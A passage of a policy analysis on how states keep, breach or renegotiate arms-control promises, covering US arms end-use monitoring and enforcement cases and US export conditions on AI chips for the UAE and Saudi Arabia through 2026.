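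Withdrawing from an agreement and violating it can be hard to tell apart. North Korea cheated first and then announced its withdrawal. Iran openly exceeded its limits and claimed that the deal permitted it. Both states offered legal arguments, but neither argument settled whether other states should treat them as having left or as having broken their word.

### Do these cases teach states not to renounce weapons?

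Many people conclude from this record that giving up weapons leaves a country open to attack. After Ukraine and Libya disarmed, Russia invaded Ukraine and NATO helped to overthrow Libya's ruler. North Korea kept its bombs, and nobody has attacked it. Its government drew this conclusion about Libya in March 2011, during the bombing. Coffey, of the Hudson Institute in Washington, writes that historians may see the Budapest Memorandum and the war as the point where efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons began to unravel. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, has said that his country "does not trust empty pledges anymore", according to Ukrinform's *Sybiha*.

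Others doubt that Ukraine and Libya gave up anything they could have used. CISAC points out that Soviet warheads had a short shelf life and that most of the plants that maintained them were in Russia. With its economy shrinking, Ukraine could not have paid for replacements, and keeping the weapons would have cost it Western aid and loans. Budjeryn adds that Ukraine's long-range missiles were built to fly more than 10,000 kilometres and could not have threatened nearby Russian targets. Libya was even further from having a deterrent, since many of its centrifuges had never been unpacked.

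Belarus and Kazakhstan, like Ukraine, gave up Soviet warheads in return for nearly identical assurances, and Russia has invaded neither. *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, in a Yale student journal, compares all three countries and concludes that assurances with no means of enforcement can't protect anyone, however the recipient behaves afterwards. That seems right, but it means that the assurances neither caused the war in Ukraine nor kept the peace in Kazakhstan. The outcomes differed because Russia had different ambitions towards each country. In 2022 Belarus dropped the commitment to be nuclear-free from its constitution, and it has since accepted Russian nuclear weapons on its territory.

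A mistaken lesson can still spread, though, because leaders act on what they believe. Iran is the best test of how far this one has spread. In 2011 Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. Four years later he accepted a nuclear deal, but one that let Iran keep its centrifuges. He seems to have concluded that Iran could accept limits on its nuclear program but should not give it up entirely. Since then Iran, which has no bomb, has suffered two rounds of attacks. Some will see the attacks as a reason to build a bomb, and others as proof that coming close to having one is the most dangerous course. No state has left the NPT since North Korea.

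South Africa, Argentina and Brazil are no less safe for having given up weapons, so the evidence does not support a general rule against doing so. Their pledges lasted partly because they didn't depend on a protector's goodwill. The evidence does support caution about what a state accepts in return. Ukraine's reactor fuel and Libya's sanctions relief arrived and could not easily be taken back, but the promises the two countries received about future conduct proved worth much less. A state that gives up a weapon for the sake of its security would do well to ask what the other side will do, by when, and what the other side will lose if it doesn't.

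| Case | Political shock | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa: nuclear weapons | Change of government, 1994 | Kept |
| Argentina and Brazil: nuclear explosives | Repeated changes of government; Argentine economic crisis, 2001 | Kept |
| Ukraine: inherited warheads | Russian attacks, 2014 and 2022 | Kept by Ukraine; Russia breached its own assurances |
| Libya: nuclear programme | Civil war and change of government, 2011 | Kept |
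| Libya: chemical weapons | Civil war and change of government, 2011 | Breached in part by Gaddafi, then honoured by his successors |
| North Korea: Agreed Framework | Change of government in Washington, 2001; crisis of 2002 | Breached by North Korea, then ended by both sides |
| Iran: 2015 nuclear deal | Change of government in Washington, 2017 | Ended by the United States in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
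| Soviet Union: germ weapons | None | Breached in secret; admitted after the change of government |
| Finland, Poland and the Baltic states: mine ban | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Ended by lawful withdrawal |
| Ukraine: mine ban | Russia's invasion, 2022 | Suspended by Ukraine, which other members reject |

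## Arms sold with end-use conditions: inspections and cut-offs

The United States has active nuclear cooperation agreements with about 25 partners, but it has supplied weapons to more than 100. Buyers accept an end-use agreement, a promise about what they may do with the weapons, who may hold them and how they will guard them. Buyers tend to use weapons in wars, so these promises are tested more often than nuclear ones, and American governments have had to decide many times whether to enforce them.

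### The three promises

The promises come from Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, the main US law on arms sales. *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, the section's text in the U.S. Code, sets out what a buyer must agree to before the US government sells it anything. The buyer may use the weapons only for the purposes for which the United States supplied them. It may not transfer them to anyone outside its own government, or let outsiders use them, without the President's consent. It must also give them "substantially the same degree of security protection" that the United States would provide.

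The main purposes Section 4 permits are internal security, legitimate self-defence and operations consistent with the UN Charter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* notes that the law defines neither "internal security" nor "legitimate self-defense", which leaves the President or Congress to interpret them in each case. Few governments admit to fighting an aggressive war, so most disputes about purpose depend on how these two phrases are interpreted.

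The transfer promise is more precise, because the President may consent to a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the item to the new holder. Since November 1999, arms contracts must also give the United States the right to verify credible reports of misuse.

### What follows a substantial violation

A violation is "substantial" if it involves a large quantity of arms or has grave consequences. A country that substantially violates any of the three promises loses American credits and loan guarantees. Under Section 3, using the arms for an unauthorized purpose is the only substantial violation that also stops cash sales and the delivery of arms already ordered. A buyer that paid cash and passed its weapons to a militia would therefore lose much less under this section than one that did the same but relied on American loans.

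The penalty also applies only if the President determines that a substantial violation has occurred or Congress does so in a joint resolution, which he can veto. Even after his own finding, the President may continue cash sales and deliveries by certifying that stopping them would have a "significant adverse impact on United States security". Congress can override that certification only with a joint resolution. The country becomes eligible again once the President decides that the violation has stopped and accepts the country's assurance that it won't happen again.

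The President must tell Congress promptly if he receives information that a substantial violation "may have occurred", but such a report has no legal consequences, so an administration can acknowledge a problem without triggering the penalty. From 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, to the Congressional Research Service review in 2012, neither a President nor Congress made the formal finding that triggers the penalty.

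Administrations have relied on looser powers instead. The United States can suspend or cancel a government sales contract in "unusual or compelling circumstances", and the Secretary of State can revoke a commercial export licence without notice. A President can therefore hold back a few aircraft for a few weeks and then release them without saying whether the buyer broke its promise. In the compliance rule, the penalty in the statute (S) is large but the chance that anyone applies it (q) is close to zero, so a buyer has to guess how severe the improvised penalty will be.

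### What inspectors look at

The Pentagon uses a programme called Golden Sentry to monitor weapons sold from government to government. Staff at American embassies must make at least one routine check every three months, usually while visiting a base for some other reason. More sensitive items, such as night-vision devices and certain missiles, get "enhanced" monitoring, which means an annual count by serial number and an inspection of the recipient's storage site. One official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that he always checked the seals on missile containers and opened any container with a broken seal.

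These checks can reveal a missing missile or an unlocked storeroom, but very little about how recipients use the weapons. An official who counts the jets in a hangar does not learn what they bombed the week before. Pentagon officials told GAO that Golden Sentry was not designed to verify how recipients use equipment and that they relied mainly on outside reports of misuse (*Northern Triangle*, 2022). In Guatemala, officials allegedly misused American-supplied Jeeps several times between 2018 and 2021, once to intimidate US embassy staff. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department recorded most of the allegations. GAO asked the Pentagon to evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how recipients use equipment. In December 2025, the Pentagon was still working with the State Department on a study.

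Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which now want American reactors or chips, fought in Yemen with American weapons. GAO found that the Pentagon had not reported on possible unauthorised use there and that the State Department could not show that it had investigated any. The lack of an official finding against the UAE is therefore weak evidence that it has kept its end-use promises.

### 158 incidents and three reports to Congress

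The State Department decides whether an incident violates end-use conditions. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined how the department made these decisions, using a Pentagon tracker that listed 158 incidents in February 2025, most of them reported since 2019. Recipients had reported 15 of the incidents themselves, and 12 had been discovered through news and social media.

Since 2019 the State Department had reported three violations to Congress and judged none of them substantial. In one, a recipient had failed to secure American equipment. In the other two, both in the same country, a hostile armed group was driving American-supplied vehicles. The department took 30 weeks to assess and report one of the vehicle cases.

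The department could not show how it had decided its cases. Of the 105 marked as closed, only 32 had a clear finding in the tracker. Another 53 were still open, 23 of them after more than three years. This does not mean the department concealed 155 violations. Some incidents were trivial, such as a storeroom with the wrong kind of lock, and in others officials had good reasons to find no breach.

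Some of the neglected cases were serious. In 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was in the tracker. The case was closed two years later, but the responsible official told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that a recipient had passed a military vehicle to a terrorist organisation.

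GAO also found signs that good relations with a buyer discourage enforcement. A Pentagon official said that embassy staff might not report poorly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship. GAO studied 12 incidents in detail and found that American officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the 12 countries involved while the incidents were under investigation. GAO chose the incidents for their variety, so they don't represent all buyers, and some may have been too minor to justify delaying a sale. But officials could produce records of their findings for only two of the 12, so they had little basis for knowing which were minor.

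The State Department did sometimes enforce the conditions. After confirming an unauthorised transfer in another case, it paused security aid to the country and redirected millions of dollars. It also accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including deadlines for investigations and written records of the results.

The audit covered only sales between governments. American companies also sell arms directly to foreign buyers under State Department licences. John Lindsay-Poland of the campaign group Stop US Arms to Mexico told The Intercept that these direct sales make up the bulk of US arms exports (*The State Department Isn't Telling Congress*).

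### Israel before and after October 2023

A war can reduce what inspectors see just as the supply of weapons grows. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025) measured this effect after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, when the United States sent $13.4 billion in military aid.

Before the war, 69 percent of the sensitive items available for inspection had up-to-date checks. By November 2024 the share had fallen to 44 percent, and checks on the rest were more than 30 days overdue, according to the Dayton Daily News. The office responsible also failed to keep accurate records of items that Israel had deployed or used up. Noury (2025) reported for Defense News that between October 2023 and April 2024, officials could not track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already used much of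 the equipment.

The auditors blamed the incomplete monitoring on travel restrictions, staff shortages and the changing security situation. They stressed that it does not imply that Israel misused the weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post. Nearly a third of the checks were already out of date in peacetime, so the war made an existing weakness worse. Sales continued over the same period, and the Pentagon notified Congress of more than $20 billion in arms sales to Israel between October 2023 and August 2025.

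Ukraine faced a similar problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the Pentagon changed its rules so that recipients in a war zone could count their own weapons and report the results. Two years later GAO found that the Pentagon had not assessed whether its wartime approach protected enough against loss or misuse. The Intercept noted that later Pentagon reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its checks. A supplier can keep up much of its monitoring during a war if it is willing to pay for the staff and checks.

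### Assurances required in 2024 and dropped in 2025

In February 2024 President Biden tried to strengthen the purpose promise. His National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20) required recipients of American arms to give written assurances that they would use them in line with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war. They also had to promise not to arbitrarily block US-supported humanitarian aid. States at war had 45 days to provide the assurances, and others had 180. The US government was to pause transfers to any state that missed its deadline.

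That May the administration told Congress that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had in some instances used American arms inconsistently with international law. It added that wartime conditions made it hard to reach conclusions about particular attacks, and it accepted Israel's assurances as credible. GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) found that the State Department had not paused any transfers because of NSM-20 or the stricter arms policy Biden had adopted the year before.

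Biden did hold back one shipment of 3,500 heavy bombs to Israel that month because he opposed a planned assault on the crowded city of Rafah. He treated this as a policy decision and made no finding that Israel had broken its promises. The United States released the smaller bombs in July 2024, and President Trump released the rest soon after returning to office in January 2025.

Trump's administration rescinded NSM-20 in February 2025, about a year after Biden issued it. The three promises in the Arms Export Control Act remained in force, since a memorandum cannot change a statute, but the government no longer had to collect the extra assurances or report on them. A separate procedure for investigating harm to civilians lasted slightly longer. The State Department received 617 reports under it between August 2023 and December 2024 but completed no investigations in that time. In December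 2025 the department said it no longer used the procedure, which no law required, though it later said it still tracked incidents of civilian harm.

It is hard to say how much this change of government weakened enforcement in practice, because the Biden administration had not stopped any arms under the memorandum either. The change did remove a warning to recipients that a later administration might have acted on. Like the 2015 Iran deal, the memorandum rested on one President's authority, so his successor could drop it on his own.

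### Turkey after Cyprus

In June 1964, when Turkey was preparing to land troops on Cyprus, President Johnson invoked its promise to use American arms only for agreed purposes. He wrote to Prime Minister İsmet İnönü that a 1947 agreement required American consent before Turkey could use the arms in this way, and that he would not give it. He also suggested that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded. İnönü called off the landing.

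Ten years later, after a coup in Cyprus backed by Greece's military government, Turkey did invade, using American equipment. The administration suspended new credits and major new cash sales but let Turkey keep buying spare parts. It disagreed with Congress over whether Turkey had substantially violated the 1947 agreement. Congress then imposed an embargo on sales, credits and deliveries but allowed President Ford to delay its start. The embargo took lasting effect on 5 February 1975.

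Turkey retaliated that July by halting operations at American installations on its territory, some of which monitored Soviet missile tests. In October Congress partly lifted the embargo. President Carter argued that the embargo was weakening NATO, obtained authority to end it, and did so on 26 September 1978.

The embargo lasted more than three and a half years, but Turkey did not withdraw from Cyprus, and its troops are still there. The embargo also strained an important alliance and encouraged Turkey to build its own arms industry. Aselsan, now Turkey's largest defence electronics company, was founded in 1975. Johnson's threat worked better than the cut-off, perhaps because it reached İnönü before Turkey had committed its troops and prestige.

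### Iran's F-14s

Iran ordered 80 F-14 fighters from the United States in the 1970s and had received 79 when the 1979 revolution overthrew the Shah. That November, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter stopped deliveries of arms and spare parts because of the seizure, not because of any misuse of the weapons.

Iran used its F-14s throughout the war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988, even though the aircraft was complicated to maintain and Iran had no friendly air force to ask for parts. The only other force that flew it was the US Navy. Iranian technicians took parts from some aircraft to repair others and learned to make some components themselves, while buying agents smuggled more from abroad.

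The United States also broke its own embargo in 1985 and 1986, when the Reagan administration secretly supplied Iran with about 2,000 anti-tank missiles and parts for Hawk air-defence missiles, some through Israel, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. After the Navy retired its last F-14s in 2006, Congress banned the sale of surplus parts to keep them from Iran. Iran still had some F-14s in June 2025, when Israel bombed several on the ground.

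The cut-off has now lasted 47 years. It has left Iran with a shrinking number of ageing aircraft and no access to newer American weapons. The damage is serious, but it took decades to build up. In the war that began less than a year after the cut-off, the fighters were still among the best in the region.

Iran is also a case in which a government inherited weapons without any wish to honour the promises attached to them. The same thing happened in Afghanistan in August 2021, when the Taliban captured equipment that the Pentagon valued at about $7 billion. The government that had promised to guard it had collapsed. After a takeover like this, the supplier may have no trade left to cut off.

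### Brief suspensions and a ban on one bomb

Israel's record shows how differently presidents have treated similar conduct. The Congressional Research Service lists six occasions on which an administration considered whether Israel had broken its 1952 promise to use American arms only for defence and internal security:

| Date | Israeli action | American finding | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | Hostage rescue at Entebbe, Uganda | No violation | None |
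| April 1978 | Operations in Lebanon | "May" have violated | None |
| August 1979 | Operations in Lebanon | "May" have violated | None |
| June 1981 | Bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor | "May" have violated | Delivery of 16 aircraft suspended, until 17 August |
| July 1982 | Cluster bombs in Lebanon | "May" have violated | No new exports of cluster bombs until November 1988 |
| October 1985 | Bombing of the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunisia | No violation | None |

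The 1982 ban on cluster bomb exports to Israel was the longest and narrowest of these penalties. Cluster bombs scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and can kill civilians years later. The Reagan administration imposed the ban after reports that Israel had used the bombs against civilian areas during its siege of Beirut. The ban lasted more than six years, but Israel could still buy other American weapons and later made its own cluster munitions. In 2006 it again used American-made cluster munitions in Lebanon. The State Department told Congress the next January that Israel may have violated its agreements, but no public penalty followed.

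The Reagan administration suspended supplies to Argentina for nearly five months after Argentina used American equipment to occupy the Falkland Islands in April 1982. The administration lifted the suspension on 24 September, three months after Britain retook the islands. Other restrictions were already in place, so the suspension probably had little effect on the fighting.

Indonesia faced an even lighter penalty. President Ford and Henry Kissinger met President Suharto in Jakarta the day before Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975. According to the declassified record, Kissinger said that using American-made arms could create problems, but that it depended on whether Washington construed the operation as self-defence. After the invasion, the administration suspended new orders while it reviewed its policy. Equipment already on order kept arriving, and normal sales resumed in July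 1976. Indonesia occupied East Timor until 1999.

### Pakistan and the yearly certificate

American arms and aid to Pakistan came with a nuclear condition. In April 1979 President Carter cut off most aid because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a six-year exemption from the law Carter had applied. The Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid and agreed to sell it 40 F-16 fighters.

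Pakistan's leader, General Zia ul-Haq, assured Washington that he would not embarrass it by building a bomb. In 1984 Reagan warned him not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. American officials soon had evidence that Pakistan was exceeding that limit, but American aid continued.

Congress tried to set a firmer limit in 1985 with the Pressler amendment. Aid and arms sales to Pakistan would stop unless the President certified in writing each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of it acquiring one. Reagan certified this each year from 1986 to 1988, and George H. W. Bush did so in 1989.

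The wording left room for this, because a state could have all the parts of a bomb and still be said not to possess one until it assembled them. The administration was also lenient under a second law, which penalised countries that smuggled material for a bomb out of the United States. In 1987 an American court convicted a Pakistani-born businessman of trying to obtain special steel used in centrifuges. Reagan waived the penalty on Pakistan the next month.

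Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, and the law ended US aid and arms sales to the country. Pakistan had paid about $658 million towards 28 more F-16s, which the United States then refused to deliver and stored in the Arizona desert. Pakistan recovered the money only in a 1998 settlement, partly in goods such as wheat.

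Pakistan's nuclear programme had probably advanced between 1989 and 1990, during a new crisis with India over Kashmir, and some officials believed that it had crossed a line. That may be why President George H. W. Bush refused to sign, but the programme had also been advancing in the years when presidents signed. The cut-off did not stop Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan turned to China and France for arms. In September 2001, days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush waived the nuclear sanctions because he needed Pakistan's help with the war in Afghanistan.

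### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey was a partner in building the F-35, an American stealth fighter, and planned to buy 100. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that if Turkey operated both, the S-400's radar could collect data on how to detect the F-35. When the first Russian components arrived in July 2019, the Trump administration removed Turkey from the programme within days. Turkey had broken no promise about how to use American weapons, but the United States would not accept the security risk.

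A 2019 law also bars the transfer of F-35s to Turkey while it possesses or operates the S-400, and in December 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on Turkey's arms procurement agency. Turkey responded by speeding up work on its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in 2024 with American-made engines, and by ordering British-built Typhoons in 2025.

In July 2026 Trump said he would lift the sanctions on Turkey and might sell it F-35s (Pamuk and Hayatsever, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*, 2026). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400 and would get the F-35. Turkey has been discussing transferring its S-400s to the UAE since July, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Xinhua's *Trump pledges F-35 sales to Türkiye after Ankara gives up S-400 system* (2026). In December 2021 the UAE suspended its own talks on buying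 F-35s after objecting to American security conditions.

As of 3 December the outcome was still open. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Trump could decide on the sale once another country had the S-400s, and Turkey wants its original 100 aircraft on the original terms. Turkish officials said only that talks on the sanctions and the jets would continue (Hürriyet Daily News' *Defense officials*). Congress could still block the sale.

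### Does the supplier enforce least when it needs the buyer most?

The compliance rule predicts that a supplier will relax its conditions for the recipients it needs. The table compares the cut-offs on this point. The last column identifies the promise or arrangement at stake, which was not an end-use promise in the cases of Iran and Turkey's F-35s.

| Cut-off | Trigger | Imposed by | Length | Outcome |
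|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, most arms | Invasion of Cyprus, 1974 | Congress | Over 3½ years, partial after 8 months | Breached by the recipient, in Congress's view |
| Indonesia, new orders | Invasion of East Timor, 1975 | President | About 7 months | Waived by the supplier |
| Iran, all arms | Seizure of the US embassy, 1979 | President | 47 years so far | Ended by the supplier |
| Israel, 16 aircraft | Attack on Iraqi reactor, 1981 | President | About 10 weeks | Waived, with no finding of a breach |
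| Argentina, deliveries | Occupation of the Falklands, 1982 | President | Nearly 5 months | Waived, with no finding of a breach |
| Israel, cluster bombs | Use in Lebanon, 1982 | President | Over 6 years | Waived, with no finding of a breach |
| Pakistan, aid and arms | Nuclear programme, 1990 | Congress, by requiring a certificate | About 11 years | Waived in the 1980s, enforced in 1990, waived again in 2001 |
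| Turkey, F-35 | Purchase of the S-400, 2019 | President, then Congress | Over 7 years so far | Ended by the supplier, now under renegotiation |

Pakistan supports the prediction most clearly, because the United States changed its response to the same nuclear programme as its own needs changed. It cut off aid before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, restored it during the war, cut it again after the Soviet withdrawal and resumed it when it needed Pakistan once more. Pakistan's conduct cannot explain these changes, since the programme was much further along in 1989, when Bush certified, than in 1979, when Carter stopped aid. Indonesia also fits, because Communist forces had won in Vietnam that spring and Washington valued Suharto as an anti-communist ally.

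Turkey is the main evidence against the prediction. It was a NATO member bordering the Soviet Union and hosted bases that the United States badly wanted to keep, yet Congress cut off its arms supplies in 1975. Congress did so over the objections of the President, who would have to deal with the loss of the bases. In 2019 Turkey was still a NATO ally, but leniency would have put the F-35 and every other country that flew it at risk. Argentina was a useful partner against left-wing movements in Central America, but Washington needed Britain more. By November 1979, Iran was no longer a partner.

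The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that presidents seldom enforce conditions for long against a buyer they need, unless Congress leaves them little choice or the buyer's conduct threatens American forces or a more important ally. Most of the suspensions that presidents could lift on their own lasted between ten weeks and seven months. The exceptions were the ban on cluster bombs, which did Israel little harm, and the embargo on Iran, an enemy. The cut-offs that Congress wrote into law all lasted for years.

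This conclusion rests on eight cases, and in hindsight it is easy to decide that a supplier "needed" a buyer it treated gently. The list also leaves out threats that worked, such as Johnson's 1964 letter, because the supplier did not have to carry them out. Records of imposed sanctions understate the effect of threatened sanctions for the same reason. A President who needs a buyer may also enforce a condition privately, without outsiders knowing.

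How much the United States needs a buyer explains the end of a cut-off at least as well as its beginning. The United States resumed supplies to Turkey in 1978 while Turkish troops were still in Cyprus, and to Pakistan in 2001 after Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. Normal sales to Indonesia resumed after it had annexed East Timor. If Turkey gives up its S-400s, it will be the first buyer in the table to regain supplies by doing what the United States had asked. Part of the reason may be that Turkey still wants 100 aircraft that never left American control, whereas Iran already had its F-14s when the embargo began.

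## Conditions on access to AI chips since 2023

Congress wrote the conditions on American arms into law, but the conditions on AI chips for the Gulf states rest almost entirely on regulations, licences and announcements, which an administration can change by itself. The chip conditions date only from October 2023, and the US government has already rewritten them three times.

The record covers about three years, and no major Gulf recipient has changed its government in that time, so it doesn't show whether a new ruler in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh would keep a predecessor's chip promises. The main shocks in that period were the change of government in Washington in January 2025 and the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

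### How the Gulf came to need licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civil and military uses. It sorts countries into lettered groups, which help determine what each country can buy without a licence. The licence requirement for advanced AI chips was aimed mainly at China until October 2023, when the Biden administration extended it to the Gulf states and dozens of other countries to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through third countries.

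According to the law firm Covington, the requirement applied to three country groups. One of them, D:4, is a BIS list for controlling missile technology, and it included both the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The rule was not based on any finding that either state had misused a chip.

G42 had already come under American pressure over its links to China. It began removing its Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese investments, KSL reports. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies signed an assurance agreement. G42 took these steps before it received American chips in any quantity, which makes this the clearest case so far of a chip condition changing a recipient's behaviour. But the companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders can't check whether G42 is following it. G42's promise also didn't bind other companies in the UAE, where Huawei and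 Alibaba Cloud were still operating a year later.

### A worldwide rule that nobody had to obey

On 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Some had unlimited access, the Gulf states and others in the middle tier had limited access, and countries such as China and Russia had none.

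Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. Trump's officials had called the system too complicated and said blanket restrictions could push allies and emerging markets towards Chinese suppliers. David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy, said in Riyadh that export controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners".

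A new administration in Washington had made the Emirati nuclear terms stricter in 2009, but this one made the chip terms looser.

The Diffusion Rule is still in the regulations because BIS never formally rescinded it. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace the rule. A later administration could in principle enforce it without writing a new one. A Gulf company planning a data centre that will run for ten years has to allow for that possibility.

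### What the Gulf states promised in May 2025

Trump signed an AI agreement with the UAE in Abu Dhabi two days after his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. Besides making security commitments, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The agreement includes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, so read literally, it would eventually require the UAE to back another 5 gigawatts in the United States.

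The public statements were much less clear about what the UAE would receive. Sources told Reuters that the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned greater access to chips. Middle East AI News reports that G42 would receive 20 percent, or about 100,000 chips a year.

In Saudi Arabia, the deals of May 2025 were mostly between companies. The main Saudi buyer was Humain, a new AI company backed by the government. The US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership that November. Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, but it did not have licences for them.

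### 35,000 chips each

The first large approvals for Gulf companies came on 19 November 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It said BIS was still discussing these requirements with the companies and would monitor compliance.

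Both approvals were far smaller than the companies had hoped. G42's was about a third of its reported annual share, and Humain's was about 6 percent of its plan. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the most detailed criticism of the policy, estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre.

Just Security attributes the delay to several parts of the American government. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges. The State Department hinted at concerns about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei, and members of Congress worried about the country's wider relationship with China. The United States was therefore using the same licences to obtain both investment and security, so a buyer could not easily tell which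 was delaying its order.

UAE Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba said the authorization reflected the confidence behind U.S.-UAE cooperation (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*, 2025). Rep. Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a letter that Meeks's office published the next month, said the Commerce Department had approved about $1 billion of chips despite the recipient countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

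American and Emirati officials met in March 2026 to review the UAE agreement. The Americans acknowledged G42's progress with its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls for data centres that hold American chips, which is based partly on US government cybersecurity standards. G42 and its American partners were also exploring a "common operating picture", which would let both sides see more of how G42 managed the technology. The officials discussed how to make licensing more predictable. But by early July only a "first batch" of chips, of unknown size, had reached G42.

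### The approved list of July 2026

The rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 changed the UAE's position more than any of these steps. BIS removed the country from D:4 and from a group based on chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5, which is mostly close American allies. It also created a list of buyers in the UAE that can receive advanced chips without a licence.

| Approved buyers | Limits |
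|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud computing company, Core42 | Approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | No expiry date |

Any other company in the UAE still needs a licence, or it can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Federal Register text includes no role for the Defense and Energy departments, which normally help review export licences. BIS also said it would "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company.

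The chip rule names the Emirati military as an approved customer, whereas the UAE's nuclear agreement forbids any military use of what the United States supplies.

BIS was enforcing the licence requirement only for certain country groups, and the UAE had just left the group through which it was covered. To keep a licence requirement for the UAE, BIS fell back on the worldwide requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which its staff had disregarded for more than a year. The remaining control on Emirati companies outside the list therefore depends partly on a regulation that the administration had promised to abolish.

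#### Why Washington changed the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the easing to the UAE's status as a defence partner, its support for American interests, including in the war with Iran, and its commitment to prevent diversion. It also says the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in the United States.

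Just Security suggests that officials wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a supporter in the war, and that the Trump family's financial ties to G42's royal owner through a cryptocurrency company may have helped. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by that company for a $2 billion investment, and that Warren called on the Commerce Secretary to testify about the rule.

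Nobody outside the administration can say how much each reason counted. The war alone does not explain the change, because the administration had agreed in principle to wider chip access nine months before the war began, but it probably helped break the deadlock. The change fits the expectation that suppliers relax conditions for recipients they need during a war, and BIS was unusually open about the connection.

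### The changes in order

| Date | Change | Who made it | Stated or reported reason | Effect on Gulf buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Licence requirement extended to the Gulf | Biden administration | Chips could reach China through third countries | Stricter |
| April 2024 | Assurance agreement, after G42 began to drop Chinese equipment | G42 and Microsoft, in consultation with both governments | Access to American technology and investment | New promises by G42 |
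| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Biden administration | Control of the most advanced chips worldwide | Stricter on paper |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule dropped; agreement with the UAE | Trump administration | Restrictions could push partners towards Chinese suppliers | Looser, with new Emirati promises |
| November 2025 | Up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain | Trump administration | Spread of American AI technology | Limited access, with conditions |
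| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for approved buyers in the UAE | Trump administration | Defence ties, help in the war, the 2025 agreement | Much looser for the UAE; no change for Saudi Arabia |

The Diffusion Rule counts as ended by the supplier. The July 2026 change is harder to label, but "renegotiated" fits best because the United States gave up its licence requirement for G42, while the UAE restated its investment promises and reportedly added one about G42's ownership. The change would count as a waiver if G42 had failed to meet its earlier licence conditions, but neither side has published those conditions.

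### What recipients promise and who checks

| Promise | What it covers | Where it appears | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | Chips must stay with permitted users | Export regulations, which are public; the UAE agreement, which officials have summarised | BIS, Emirati authorities and the exporting companies |
| Security | Protection of data centres against theft and intrusion | Unpublished licence conditions; G42's own controls | BIS, with G42 and its American partners |
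| Reporting | Information for BIS about the chips | Unpublished licence conditions | BIS |
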